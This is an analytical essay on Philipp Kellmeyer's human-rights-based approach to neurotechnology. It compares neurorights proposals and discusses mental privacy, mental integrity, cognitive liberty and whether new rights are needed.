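# Philipp Kellmeyer's human-rights-based approach to neurotechnology and neurorights

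## Kellmeyer, neurotechnology and the first proposals for neurorights

Philipp Kellmeyer is a neurologist who argues that existing human rights are a sufficient foundation for protecting the mind against misuse of neurotechnology, meaning devices that measure the brain's structure or activity, intervene in it, or do both. In *‘Neurorights’* (2022), a chapter of the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, he says the ways of applying those rights to such devices are still inadequate. "Neurorights" is an umbrella term for the rights, new or existing, that protect a person's brain and mind. Since 2017, lawyers, neuroscientists and philosophers have disagreed about whether some of those rights still have to be created.

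Kellmeyer came to the question from medicine. According to his profile at the Universität Mannheim, *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Philipp Kellmeyer, M.Phil.*, he studied medicine in Heidelberg and Zurich and experimental psychology at Cambridge. His research has covered brain imaging and the clinical use of brain–computer interfaces, systems that read brain activity and use it to control something, such as a robotic arm or a text program. Since November 2019 he has led a laboratory in the neurosurgery department of Freiburg's university hospital. The University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Philipp Kellmeyer* lists it first as the Neuroethics and AI Ethics Lab and now as the Human-Technology Interaction Lab. In September 2023 he also became junior professor for Responsible AI and Digital Health at Mannheim. He is not a lawyer, and in a footnote to the 2022 chapter he describes his account of the legal debate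 as an outside view. This matters because his main claim is partly about how much existing law can do.

### What the devices do, and what AI adds

*Minding rights* (Ligthart, Ienca et al., 2023), whose corresponding author is Kellmeyer, sorts neurotechnology by whether a device measures brain activity, intervenes in it, or does both. Electroencephalography (EEG), for example, only measures electrical activity, through electrodes on the scalp. Deep brain stimulation intervenes through implanted electrodes that send electrical pulses into a chosen region, for instance to treat Parkinson's disease. A closed-loop device measures brain activity and adjusts its stimulation in response, in real time. Drugs and psychotherapy also change the brain, but the term "neurotechnology" does not cover them.

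AI matters here because a recording of brain activity means little until it is interpreted. Kellmeyer reports that deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, has outperformed conventional algorithms in brain–computer interfaces. It also distinguishes normal EEG recordings from pathological ones well. One system he cites is a mobile robotic assistant for people with limited ability to communicate.

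AI can also combine brain data (recordings of brain structure or activity) with everything else a company knows about a person. Kellmeyer expects systems that combine physiological, behavioural and biographical data to become good at inferring mental states and predicting behaviour, including what someone is about to buy. The consumer market is moving in that direction. *Neue Neurotechnologien* (2026), the programme for a March 2026 hearing of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), includes a summary by the neurotechnology researcher Laura Bernáez Timón, who reports that consumer firms in the field now outnumber medical ones. These firms put sensors into earbuds, headphones and glasses. So far, such devices are less precise than clinical systems, but even a rough measure of attention or fatigue reveals more when a platform can combine it with a user's online behaviour.

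### The human rights already in place

Four texts come up throughout the debate. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 protects privacy in Article 12 and freedom of thought in Article 18, though as a declaration it does not bind states. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes both protections treaty obligations, and also protects people facing a criminal charge from having to testify against themselves. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 protects private life, but lets states restrict that right for purposes such as preventing crime. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, adopted in 2000, protects personal data and is the only one of the four to name mental integrity, in Article 3.

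None of them mentions neuroscience. The two proposals of 2017 opened a dispute over whether this omission is a gap or merely reflects the normal generality of human rights law.

### Ienca and Andorno's four rights

*On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) traces the idea of a right over one's own mind to work on "cognitive liberty" in the early 2000s. Marcello Ienca, then at the University of Basel's institute for biomedical ethics, and Roberto Andorno, then at Zurich's law school, proposed a fuller catalogue of rights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017).

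Ienca and Andorno reason by analogy with genetics. When access to genetic information grew in the 1990s, states adopted international declarations on it. These declarations created an entirely new right, the right not to know one's own genetic information. Ienca and Andorno expect neuroscience to force a similar change. To show that the matter is pressing, they cite laboratory results of the time. In one experiment, participants privately decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and researchers could tell which from brain activity with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In another, a computer identified each of 45 volunteers with 94% accuracy from the way their brains responded to a list of acronyms. These are modest examples of "mind reading" performed on cooperative subjects, and the argument depends more on expected progress than on what the devices could do then.

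The rights they propose are these:

- **Cognitive liberty.** In the literature this covers both the freedom to use neurotechnology and the freedom to refuse it. Ienca and Andorno take up only the refusal: nobody may force a device on you.
- **Mental privacy.** This protects the brain information that a device records, and also the neural activity it comes from. People normally filter what they disclose by choosing what to say. They cannot filter their brainwaves in the same way, and a device might record these without their noticing.
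- **Mental integrity.** Here the starting point is Article 3 of the EU Charter, which Ienca and Andorno read as a right to mental health and want to widen. An act threatens mental integrity, on their account, if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm.
- **Psychological continuity.** This protects personal identity, a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices, against alteration by others without consent. It does not require harm. One of their examples is advertising that shows an image for less than 30 milliseconds, too briefly for conscious perception, in order to shift a preference.

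They announce four new rights in their abstract, but they describe one of these, mental integrity, as an existing right that they "reconceptualise". They also do not treat the rights as absolute. For example, they see some initial reason to let a court order a brain scan of someone suspected of a serious crime, and they leave open whether this would amount to forced self-incrimination.

The distinction between mental integrity and psychological continuity is the weakest part of the scheme. Ienca and Andorno concede that the two may overlap, and say that harm separates them. Yet they list "induction of pain" among the things that attackers who take over a brain implant could do without violating mental integrity. It is hard to see how deliberately causing someone pain could not be harm.

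### From four concerns to five rights

The other proposal appeared in *Nature* that November. Yuste, Goering and colleagues (2017) wrote *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* on behalf of a group of neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers, including people from Google and the neurotechnology start-up Kernel, who had met at Columbia University in May. The paper begins with an invented case in which a paralysed man moves a robotic arm through a chip in his brain. One day, while he is frustrated with the research team, the robotic hand crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. He apologises for what he assumes was a malfunction, but wonders whether his frustration played a part.

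Under their first heading, privacy and consent, they argue that citizens should have a right to keep their "neural data" private, and that companies should collect it only from people who opt in. They also recognize that consent alone is not enough, because data from people who share willingly, combined with data from internet searches and fitness trackers, could support good enough conclusions about people who refused. They therefore want strict regulation of the sale and use of neural data, perhaps modeled on the laws against selling human organs.

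Their most far-reaching proposals concern agency and identity. They cite a man who had used a brain stimulator to treat depression for seven years and was no longer sure whether his actions came from the device, the illness or himself. They want identity and agency protected as basic human rights through "neurorights" clauses in international treaties and instruments such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Because the Declaration is not binding, they also call for a new international convention that would define prohibited uses of neurotechnology and machine intelligence. They model it on the convention against enforced disappearance and propose that a United Nations working group review whether states comply.

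They treat their other two concerns, augmentation (the use of devices to extend normal abilities) and bias, differently. For augmentation, they ask for national and international guidelines limiting it and for strict regulation of military use. For bias, they ask that countermeasures become the norm in machine learning and that likely users, especially marginalised ones, have a say in design. The comment thus calls for regulation and better engineering, but does not present either concern as a human right.

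The Neurorights Foundation, the advocacy group that carries the proposal forward, now promotes five rights. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* lists them as free will, mental privacy, personal identity, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from bias. The Foundation's own page calls free will "agency" and personal identity "identity". Agency and identity have become separate items, and augmentation and bias, which the earlier comment had left to guidelines and engineering, are now listed as rights. The emphasis on augmentation has also shifted from limiting it to distributing it fairly. The Foundation still words that item as a call for guidelines, but words the other four as statements of what individuals must have.

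### The two lists side by side

| What is at stake | Ienca and Andorno | Neurorights Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information about the mind | Mental privacy | Mental privacy |
| Alteration of the mind or the self | Mental integrity (with harm); psychological continuity (harm not required) | Personal identity |
| Control over one's own choices | Cognitive liberty, as a right to refuse | Free will |
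| Who gets enhancing devices | No counterpart | Fair access to mental augmentation |
| Discrimination built into technology | No counterpart | Protection from bias |

Only mental privacy appears on both lists under the same name. For alteration of the self, Ienca and Andorno have two rights, while the Foundation puts mental integrity and the sense of self under the single heading of identity. In his slides for the German Ethics Council, *Mentale Integrität und Vulnerabilität als ethische Herausforderungen bei Neurotechnologien*, Kellmeyer (2026) instead treats personal identity as one area of mental integrity, so that protecting mental integrity should ideally protect identity as well. His arrangement has the advantage of needing only one right, which is already in the EU Charter, rather than Ienca and Andorno's two.

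Free will and cognitive liberty are less alike than the table suggests. Cognitive liberty, as Ienca and Andorno use the term, is about coercion, and they accept that it only partly covers intrusions the victim does not know about. Free will is a much broader and vaguer idea. A court could find out whether an employer forced a worker to wear a headset, but philosophers would disagree about whether the worker's will was free.

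Fair access and protection from bias are claims to equal treatment, which makes them different in kind from everything else on either list. A company that sells a memory implant only to the rich does not read or alter the minds of people who go without it. The *Nature* comment illustrates bias with two programs that do not involve the brain, an advertising algorithm that showed women worse-paid jobs than men and a program that wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. The closest thing in Ienca and Andorno's paper is the freedom to use neurotechnology, the half of cognitive liberty that they set aside, but that freedom does not help someone who cannot afford a device. The two claims can still be important, but they seem to fit better under a general right against discrimination than under a right over the mind. Kellmeyer's chapter includes neither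 and concentrates on mental privacy and mental integrity, to which Ligthart and colleagues add cognitive liberty.

The Foundation is inconsistent about whether the rights it proposes are new. It heads one page of its website "New Human Rights for the Age of Neurotechnology". On another page, in a note under its list of the five rights, it writes that they "are not new human rights" and rest on existing treaties or on further interpretation of them. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear whether the Foundation changed its mind or describes the rights differently to different readers.

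### Kellmeyer's own signature

In his chapter, Kellmeyer places the *Nature* comment, together with Ienca and Andorno's paper, in the camp of rights reformism, the view that fundamental rights must be added or amended to protect the mind. He had co-authored the comment himself. The printed version names only Yuste and Goering at the top and refers readers to an online list for the rest, but the University of California's record of the comment lists him as an author. The University of Freiburg's *Article published in Nature* announced his co-authorship at the time, and the comment is among the selected publications in his entry for the 2026 hearing. In the chapter, he cites it as the work of "Yuste and others" without mentioning his part in it.

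He also co-authored the longer paper that grew out of the same workshop, *Recommendations for Responsible Development and Application of Neurotechnologies* (Goering, Klein and colleagues, 2021). Several of its ten recommendations concern consent, encryption and bias. The first recommendation is to establish neurorights, such as mental liberty, mental privacy and mental integrity. For brain data, this would mean that nobody may compel a person to give up such data or to have data or code written into the brain, and that some commercial uses would be unlawful even with the person's consent.

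Kellmeyer did not necessarily reverse himself between 2017 and 2022. The 2017 comment was a short compromise text with 25 names on it, and his signature does not show that he agreed with every line. The 2021 paper had already moved some way from the comment. Its recommendation on neurorights drops the call for a new convention and begins with the words "Building on existing human rights frameworks". In it, Goering and colleagues describe the rights they want as a rethinking of ones that the law already recognises, such as freedom of thought and bodily integrity, which is close to the position Kellmeyer took in his own name a year later.

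## What mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty protect

Whether existing human rights protect the mind well enough depends partly on what they have to protect. In his 2022 chapter, Kellmeyer describes mental privacy and mental integrity as still "under construction" and counts their vagueness as one of the two main problems of the debate. In Ligthart et al. (2023), he and 18 co-authors settled on minimal definitions of mental privacy, mental integrity and cognitive liberty. The group included Ienca and Andorno, who had proposed new rights, and Christoph Bublitz, a Hamburg legal scholar who would rather reinterpret the old ones. They leave that dispute open and acknowledge in a note that not all of them agree with every point in the paper.

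### Mental privacy

In the chapter, Kellmeyer defines mental privacy as "the domain of a person's active brain processes and experiences", by which he means perceptions, thoughts, emotions and acts of will. He adds that these are very hard or even impossible to access from outside. This definition names what is worth protecting but does not mention any protection. It also makes inaccessibility part of the definition, so the domain would shrink whenever decoding improved. Once a device could pick up a person's silent counting, that counting would no longer fall under mental privacy, even though the person would then start to need it.

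He may have worded it this way because he thinks of mental privacy as an "anthropological good", his term for a basic dimension of human life, such as food or shelter, that people across cultures want protected, prior to any legal claim. But with mental privacy, people presumably want control over who knows their thoughts. Kellmeyer puts this better two pages later, where he describes informational privacy as people's autonomy over the collection, access and use of data and information about themselves.

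Ligthart and colleagues say the right to mental privacy protects against certain forms of access to one's mind. This definition avoids both problems, because it names a protection and holds however good the devices become. But it leaves open which forms of access count. Brain reading could reveal a mental state that someone has kept hidden, or help a court check whether a witness is telling the truth. A court could also trust a brain scan over an injured person's own account of their pain. That person has already told the court about the pain, so they lose authority over their own mind more than secrecy.

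What the observer obtains also matters. Kellmeyer separates data, information and knowledge. Data are numbers or words without relationships between them, information includes those relationships, and knowledge is what someone infers from the information. With an EEG headset, for example, the raw voltages would be data, a pattern of falling attention every afternoon would be information, and the conclusion that the wearer is bored with her job would be knowledge. An employer could receive that conclusion without seeing the voltages, so encrypting the recordings would not be enough to protect her privacy. In 2022 Kellmeyer left open which of these the law should protect. By 2026 he preferred to regulate what people use the data for.

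### Inner speech as a test

Inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that many people do while reading or remembering, is a good test because it is private but made of words, which decoders handle comparatively well. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with little or no intelligible speech left, three because of the nerve disease ALS and one after a stroke. All four had tiny electrode arrays in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Speech devices of this kind normally require users to try to speak, which is tiring, so the researchers wanted to know whether imagining the words would be enough.

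The researchers were able to decode imagined speech, but with errors. In a first test with seven short words, they identified one participant's imagined words 73% of the time, compared with 98% when the participant tried to say them aloud. Guessing would have been right 14% of the time. They then decoded whole imagined sentences in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong, depending on the participant. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, tested with two participants, the error rate ranged from 26% to 54%.

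These participants wanted the device to read them, so the experiments in which nobody asked for inner speech matter more for mental privacy. In one, a participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could tell similar sequences apart better than chance using signals from a speech-related area of the motor cortex, probably because the participant was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". The effect disappeared with a single arrow, and also with a line drawing, which people tend to remember visually. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. Freer thoughts, such as a favourite film quote, produced mostly gibberish with a few plausible phrases. The researchers did not publish these phrases because they could not tell whether the phrases reflected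 what the participants had been thinking.

That uncertainty is a separate problem. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a review from September 2026, stresses what speech implants can do for people who have lost their speech, but it also lists the interpretation of generated content, alongside privacy and consent, among the questions that inner-speech decoding raises. A language model that turns weak signals into fluent sentences may supply words the person never thought. Protection against access does not fit this case well, because other people believe they have read the person's mind without having gained access to it.

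Kunz and colleagues also tested ways to prevent unintended decoding of inner speech. In the motor cortex, inner speech looks like a weaker version of attempted speech, and a decoder trained only on attempted speech picked up some inner speech. But attempted speech comes with a signal of the intention to move, so they could train a decoder to ignore speech that lacked this signal. For people who prefer to use inner speech, they added a keyword that the user imagines to unlock the system. According to MDLinx's *Breakthrough tech translates thoughts to speech*, the system recognised the keyword with 98.75% reliability for one participant. Both safeguards protect against accidental decoding, but they are software settings, so they would do little against an operator who wanted to listen in.

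*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) treats the results from implants as having settled that inner speech can be decoded. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink is now running a trial of an implant that turns imagined speech into audible words in the patient's former voice. Decoding inner speech from outside the skull is much harder. *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026) describes the task as different in kind from decoding imagined movements, and notes that no published deep-learning design had yet been evaluated on more than one inner-speech dataset. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* that the scientists got an average of 29% of characters wrong using magnetic brain scans. Their volunteers were typing sentences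 they had memorised, so the scans captured people who were moving their fingers.

At the hearing of the Deutscher Ethikrat in March 2026, Kellmeyer agreed that implants can now decode imagined speech very well, down to single speech sounds. But he warned against equating thought with what people can put into words. Thought also includes moods, dreams, mental images and half-formed thoughts, and "we are far from being able to read those out precisely" (our translation). Ienca had just shown the Council pictures that an AI model had reconstructed from the brain activity of people watching videos. Those people were seeing the images rather than imagining them, so this does not refute Kellmeyer, but it suggests that mental content will not stay unreadable just because it is wordless. That is another reason to prefer the 2023 definition, which does not depend on what devices cannot do.

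### Mental integrity

In the chapter, Kellmeyer first describes mental integrity as protecting the intactness of the brain's structure and functions and of the experiences that go with them. He later uses the term for the ability to integrate those experiences into a single sense of self, so he again uses one term for both the protection and the thing it protects. Ligthart and colleagues describe the right to mental integrity as protecting against certain forms of unwanted or unwarranted interference with one's mind.

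Ligthart and colleagues model the right to mental integrity on the right to bodily integrity, which many people justify by saying that we own ourselves or are sovereign over ourselves. Since being a self depends on the mind, the same reasoning should cover the mind too. One objection is that the brain is part of the body, which would make a separate right superfluous. They respond with the example of "non-invasive" stimulation, which sends a weak current or a magnetic pulse through the scalp. It does not significantly change the brain's anatomy, so it arguably interferes with the body only slightly or not at all. Using it on a person without consent could still interfere severely with that person's mind, and a law that protected only the body would not cover that interference.

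The example describes a possible harm that researchers have not observed. Kellmeyer's chapter reports no evidence of serious adverse effects from the common forms of stimulation through the scalp, but he cites studies in which meditation, mindfulness and psychotherapy sometimes seriously harmed people's mental health. He also mentions other threats to mental integrity that don't involve a brain device, such as nudging (arranging choices so that people tend to pick a certain option), subliminal cues, and apps whose designers exploit the brain's reward mechanisms to keep people engaged.

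If meditation and phone apps can damage mental integrity, though, it is hard to say what does not interfere with it, because people constantly change each other's beliefs, desires and moods. Ligthart and colleagues concede that the right could become very broad unless someone can distinguish violations from harmless influence, such as honest argument. In his slides for the hearing, Kellmeyer requires informed consent, proportionality and protection against manipulation that the person does not notice. Consent alone cannot separate violations from harmless influence, since nobody consents in advance to an argument that upsets them and most users of an addictive app accepted its terms.

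The scope of protection therefore depends mostly on what counts as manipulation. Bublitz suggested a test that could help, although he was discussing freedom of thought at the hearing. He would accept influence through communication as long as it involves no physical coercion and respects the other person as an independent thinker. This test would allow an upsetting argument but not subliminal cues. Nudges and apps are harder to classify, since people could reasonably disagree about whether offering an endless feed respects users as thinkers.

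Kellmeyer sees a deeper difficulty in judging whether an intervention has damaged someone's mental integrity. The judgment depends on what an intact self is, and psychologists and philosophers have many incompatible ideas about that. His example is LSD and psilocybin, which can produce what researchers call "ego dissolution". Someone who thinks of the self as the story people tell about their lives might see no damage if the person can fit the experience into that story, while someone who thinks of the self as rooted in bodily experience might see a serious disruption. Kellmeyer therefore wants researchers who study how devices, drugs or nudges affect the mind to state which model of the self they use. He also wants philosophers, psychologists and clinicians to work towards shared models that they can test.

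This is convincing as a demand on research but probably too strong for the law. It is hard to think of a model on which deliberately inducing a psychosis would leave the self intact. Kellmeyer himself points out, when discussing mental privacy, that courts can deal with perjury and hate speech without a scientific account of what went on in anyone's head. They could treat severe distress the same way. The choice of model matters most when a person feels well but has changed.

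### Identity, vulnerability and the case of Rita Leggett

By 2026, Kellmeyer had a working model for such cases. He describes personal identity as a coherent self over time, in which values, preferences, emotions and the way people describe themselves work together. Stimulation might change any of these without the person noticing. Because he counts identity as part of mental integrity, an intervention could violate a person's mental integrity without making them ill.

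Kellmeyer also asked the Council to consider vulnerability, a heightened susceptibility to harm, exploitation or unfair influence. It depends on the situation, can change over time and often has several sources at once, such as illness and poverty. It matters partly because it weakens consent. Suffering can distort how a psychiatric patient judges the risks of a treatment, and people with dementia may be able to consent one day but not the next. He does not consider a child's agreement combined with the parents' permission sufficient protection.

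Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl, a member of the Council, objected that this view focused heavily on deficits, whereas the Council tries in its own papers to show vulnerability as a resource too. Kellmeyer conceded that his talk had focused on protection, but replied that knowing where people are vulnerable also shows where they need support, and that developers could prioritise devices that provide it. For someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, a communication device could be an "autonomy prosthesis" (our translation). This is a good answer about priorities, but it does not quite meet the objection, because in his example the resource is the device, and vulnerability is still the lack it makes up for.

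In 2023, the philosopher Frederic Gilbert, Ienca and the neurologist Mark Cook analysed the case of Rita Leggett as a possible human rights issue. Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant in 2010 that recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medication in time. She came to regard the device as part of herself. When NeuroVista, the company behind it, ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the implant but failed, and surgeons removed it against her wishes.

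The implant measured Leggett's brain activity but did not stimulate it. If mental integrity concerned only brain functions, it would be hard to find a violation, because the surgeons removed a warning system and left her brain working as it had before the trial. Any wrong would lie in the operation on her body or the loss of a treatment. But Kellmeyer's definition includes the experiences tied to brain functions, and one of the approaches he mentions treats the tools people think with as part of their cognition. On that view, removing the implant took away part of her mind. Whether the removal violated her mental integrity therefore depends on the model of the self, as Kellmeyer argues.

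The concept of vulnerability fits the case more easily. Leggett depended on the implant, and on a company's finances, only because she had joined the trial. Schlögl-Flierl's objection also applies here, because a policy aimed only at protecting vulnerable patients might have kept the device from her.

### Cognitive liberty

Cognitive liberty expresses Leggett's wish to keep using a device better than mental privacy or mental integrity does, but Kellmeyer's chapter barely uses the term. Ligthart and colleagues define it as protection of one's mental self-determination and compare several accounts of what this includes.

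Bublitz includes both of the usual parts of cognitive liberty, the freedom to use neurotechnology and the freedom to refuse it. The American legal scholar Nita Farahany describes cognitive liberty as a bundle of rights over one's own brain and mental experiences, including freedom of thought, access to one's own brain and mind, the freedom to alter them, and the right to refuse changes. She thinks society may weigh the bundle as a whole against its negative effects on others, and treats only some parts of it, notably freedom of thought, as absolute. Ienca and Andorno worked out only the right to refuse in 2017, but they recognise a wider idea behind it. They borrow the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, or freedom from obstacles and coercion, and positive liberty, which here means being able to take control of one's own mental life.

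The right to refuse clearly applies when an employer requires neurotechnology. Ienca told the Council that some state-backed companies in China, particularly in nuclear power plant safety, report requiring employees to wear EEG headsets. A harder case would be an office where some people choose to wear stimulation headsets, hoping to concentrate better. If the headsets worked, colleagues might feel unable to refuse them, even though nobody had forced them. A ban would protect these colleagues but take away the others' freedom to use the headsets. Bublitz's two freedoms do not settle this conflict. Farahany's account at least allows for it, because she would weigh the liberty against its harms to society.

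Some scholars would rely on the existing right to freedom of thought. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza, another of Kellmeyer's co-authors, has argued that this right can deal with every human rights problem that neurotechnology raises. Ienca disagrees because he thinks the right was mainly about freedoms people exercise in society, such as conscience and religion, and not about thinking and feeling as such. Farahany considers cognitive liberty broader than freedom of thought because it also covers looking into one's own mind and altering it. The two rights also differ in strength, since the inner part of freedom of thought allows no exceptions, while a right to use any brain device whatever the consequences would be hard to defend.

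Kellmeyer's notions of mental privacy and mental integrity cover much of the right to refuse neurotechnology, since forcing a stimulator on someone interferes with their mind and forcing a recording device on them gives others access to it. The two notions don't obviously cover the freedom to use a device. One solution would be to define mental integrity more broadly. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee understands integrity as people's ability to control what happens to their body, their mental state and the related data. Ligthart and colleagues observe that, on this reading, mental integrity could include cognitive liberty.

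They also warn against treating the three notions as independent principles, because influencing someone's mind usually requires first gaining access to it. One of their examples, which they call speculative, is a closed-loop device that monitors an offender's brain and stimulates it to prevent an angry outburst. The monitoring affects mental privacy, since the device could detect anger the offender has never shown. The stimulation affects mental integrity. And if the only alternative is prison, it is doubtful whether the offender is free to refuse. Deleting the recordings at once would ease the privacy problem, but the device would still be changing the offender's mood. An offender who came to prefer the calmer self might end up in Leggett's position, wanting to keep the device after the sentence ended.

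## Whether protecting the mind needs new human rights

Whether a court could help someone in Leggett's position, or a worker whose employer insists on a headset, depends on which rights the law gives them. Kellmeyer thinks the necessary rights already exist. His argument, which he makes as a neurologist and not as a legal scholar, comes down to four claims:

1. Mental privacy and mental integrity are anthropological goods that the law should protect.
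2. Existing fundamental rights, such as freedom of thought, are a sufficient foundation for protecting them.
3. People are still poorly protected because there are too few ways of applying those rights.
4. New fundamental rights would have costs of their own, namely more conflicts between rights and perhaps an inflation of rights.

Kellmeyer concludes that the work lies in applying existing rights. Reformists agree that the law should protect the mind, and so do supporters of rights conservatism, the view that existing fundamental rights protect it well enough. Kellmeyer also makes the stronger claim that people have wanted such protection throughout history and across cultures, but gives no evidence about the mind in particular. Ienca's history of the idea in *On Neurorights* provides a little evidence. The Indian emperor Ashoka issued edicts promoting respect for freedom of conscience in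 the third century BC, and Elizabeth I of England reportedly disliked making "windows into men's souls", though both examples are mainly about religion.

The sociologist Armin Nassehi offered a better argument at the March 2026 hearing of the Deutscher Ethikrat. He said that people can talk to each other only because they cannot see what the others think of them. A technology that revealed those thoughts would change a basic condition of human life. Bublitz replied that this strengthens the philosophical case for freedom of thought. Nassehi's argument is a good reason to protect the mind, but it leaves open whether the protection should come from an old right or a new one.

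### What existing law already covers

Kellmeyer describes the sufficiency of existing rights as an assumption of his approach. He does not really argue for it, and the only right he names at that point is freedom of thought. The best support for the assumption is in the later paper by Ligthart and colleagues, who searched the main human rights texts for protection of the mind.

They found the most on mental integrity. A network of legal experts set up by the European Commission read Article 3 of the EU Charter as "a fairly broad right" that covers treatment much less severe than torture. The experts' examples include compulsory treatment with psychoactive drugs, strong noise and brainwashing. Stimulating someone's brain against their will would easily fit that list.

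Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights mentions only private and family life, home and correspondence. But the European Court of Human Rights has read a right to mental integrity into "private life" and applied it to bullying at school and to a well-founded fear of physical abuse. Article 17 of the UN disability convention says people with disabilities have a right to respect for their mental integrity "on an equal basis with others". The wording seems to presuppose that everyone else already has this right.

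None of these examples involves a brain device, and Ligthart and colleagues concede that the exact scope of the right is still unclear. Bublitz told the Council that the open question is whether the right covers interventions that do not damage health. He thinks it can, because these rights are meant to develop, but added that this is not yet settled law. It is therefore uncertain whether the right would cover a headset that made its wearer slightly more compliant without making them ill.

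According to *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, the Neurorights Foundation analysed seven human rights treaties, found that they did not protect brain data sufficiently, and concluded that amendments or new rights were needed. The finding is fair if it means that the treaties lack specific rules, but human rights treaties rarely have specific rules about any technology. Ligthart and colleagues point out that brain data usually relate to an identifiable person, so in most cases they will count as personal data, which the EU Charter protects.

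### How far freedom of thought reaches

Freedom of thought matters most to the dispute because its inner part is absolute, meaning states may not weigh it against other aims. If that right covered everything in the mind, a new right would seem to add little.

Ienca doubts that the right to freedom of thought is enough to protect the mind, since he reads it as mainly a right to conscience and religion. Hans-Georg Dederer, who chaired this part of the hearing, raised a similar objection. He noted that legal texts always list freedom of thought together with freedom of belief and conscience, so it might not be a separate right. Bublitz replied that the drafters of the Universal Declaration deliberately put thought first, as the general right from which the other two derive. The UN Human Rights Committee also reads the right broadly, as covering thoughts on all matters.

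The drafting history makes Bublitz's reading the more convincing one for thinking. His case is weaker for emotions, as he admits. He told the Council that protecting emotions might be just as important, but that the right is called freedom of thought and lawyers can interpret a word only so broadly. Ienca says in *On Neurorights* that the right could take the place of the proposed new rights only if it covered all mental states, including emotional and unconscious ones. This is a problem for Kellmeyer, whose description of mental privacy includes emotions and acts of will. To protect these, he has to rely on privacy and mental integrity, which states may restrict.

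An absolute right also has to be narrow, or it would forbid too much. Dederer suggested that it could not protect just any thought, such as mental arithmetic. Helmut Frister, the Council's chair, disagreed, saying he would not want anyone to read his thoughts even if he were only solving a maths puzzle. Bublitz sided with Frister, arguing that thinking jumps between the profound and the banal, and that people who feared someone was reading their thoughts would start to censor themselves. He would therefore protect the whole "space of thought" (our translation), but only against technological interference.

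Psychiatry is a difficult case for this view because doctors sometimes give patients antipsychotic drugs against their will, and these drugs are intended to change how the patients think. Bublitz replies that freedom of thought also includes the ability to think independently, so a treatment that restores this ability need not violate it. That conclusion seems correct, but it brings some weighing back into a right that was supposed to exclude it, because someone still has to decide whose thinking needs restoring.

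There is very little case law on protecting the mind. Bublitz said that the right to freedom of thought was forgotten for decades and had no practical effect. His one German example is a 2011 decision of the Federal Court of Justice. Police had bugged a suspect's car and recorded him talking to himself. The court refused to admit the recording because thoughts have absolute protection, which must extend to thinking aloud in private. The judges reached this decision without an explicit right to rely on, since Germany's constitution does not mention freedom of thought. The decision is encouraging for Kellmeyer, but it is a single case and involved a microphone rather than neurotechnology.

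### Would a new right do better?

Reformists also argue against relying on existing rights, saying that the people who wrote them could not have foreseen devices that read or change brain activity and that courts would take too long to extend them case by case.

The drafters of existing human rights law did not foresee neurotechnology, but that is a weak argument for new rights, because old texts can be applied to new technologies. According to Bublitz, the drafters of the 1948 Universal Declaration were worried about mass media and the pressures of mass society, and they chose general words. UN bodies now apply the privacy article of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. Courts have also derived seemingly new rights from old texts. The European Court of Human Rights developed a right to identity out of "private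 life", and Dederer reminded the Council that Germany's Constitutional Court has created new fundamental rights in response to technology.

The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. A new human right needs the agreement of many states, and nine years after the first proposals, the international texts on neurotechnology that Ienca listed for the Council were only recommendations. Even if states agreed, the text would be abstract. Courts would have to work out what it meant in particular cases with no case law to start from, whereas they already have a little on freedom of thought.

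An explicit right would still have some advantages. A judge would not have to ask whether a mood is a "thought", and legislators would find it harder to ignore the subject. Farahany, who favours a new right to cognitive liberty, told *The Controversial Push* that such a right could also cover inferences about people's minds from any biometric data, even where no device had touched the brain.

In the same article, the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre objects that a call for new rights starts with a claim about existing rights. If campaigners say that present law does not protect the mind, a company's lawyers can quote them in court. Reformists could answer that they only mean the protection is uncertain, but that message is much less effective in a campaign.

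Kellmeyer argues that the main shortage is in ways of applying rights, and part of the evidence supports him. Ligthart and colleagues note that in many countries international law has no effect in the courts unless parliament passes a law to give it effect. Without such a law, a plaintiff there could not rely on a new treaty right any more than on an existing one. But the rights also need to be interpreted, before they are applied or at least at the same time. A consumer protection agency can't enforce mental integrity against the maker of the mood-shifting headset if nobody knows whether harmless changes of mood violate it. Kellmeyer partly recognises this when he complains about vague concepts, but he treats clarifying them as a task for philosophers and scientists more than for courts.

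### Conflicts and inflation

Kellmeyer's first objection to new rights is that each one makes it harder to balance fundamental rights against one another. This is true, but reading existing rights more broadly has the same effect. Suppose a court wants to order a brain scan of a suspect. If the scan affects only private life, the state may be able to justify it as a way of fighting crime. If it also affects freedom of thought, the state cannot justify it, because that right is absolute. Ligthart and colleagues say that lawyers still need a theory of when information about the mind deserves this absolute protection and when it deserves only the weaker protection of privacy. The problem therefore exists without any new right, and a carefully written one might even reduce it by defining what courts may order.

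The objection works better against lists of overlapping rights, such as Ienca and Andorno's mental integrity and psychological continuity.

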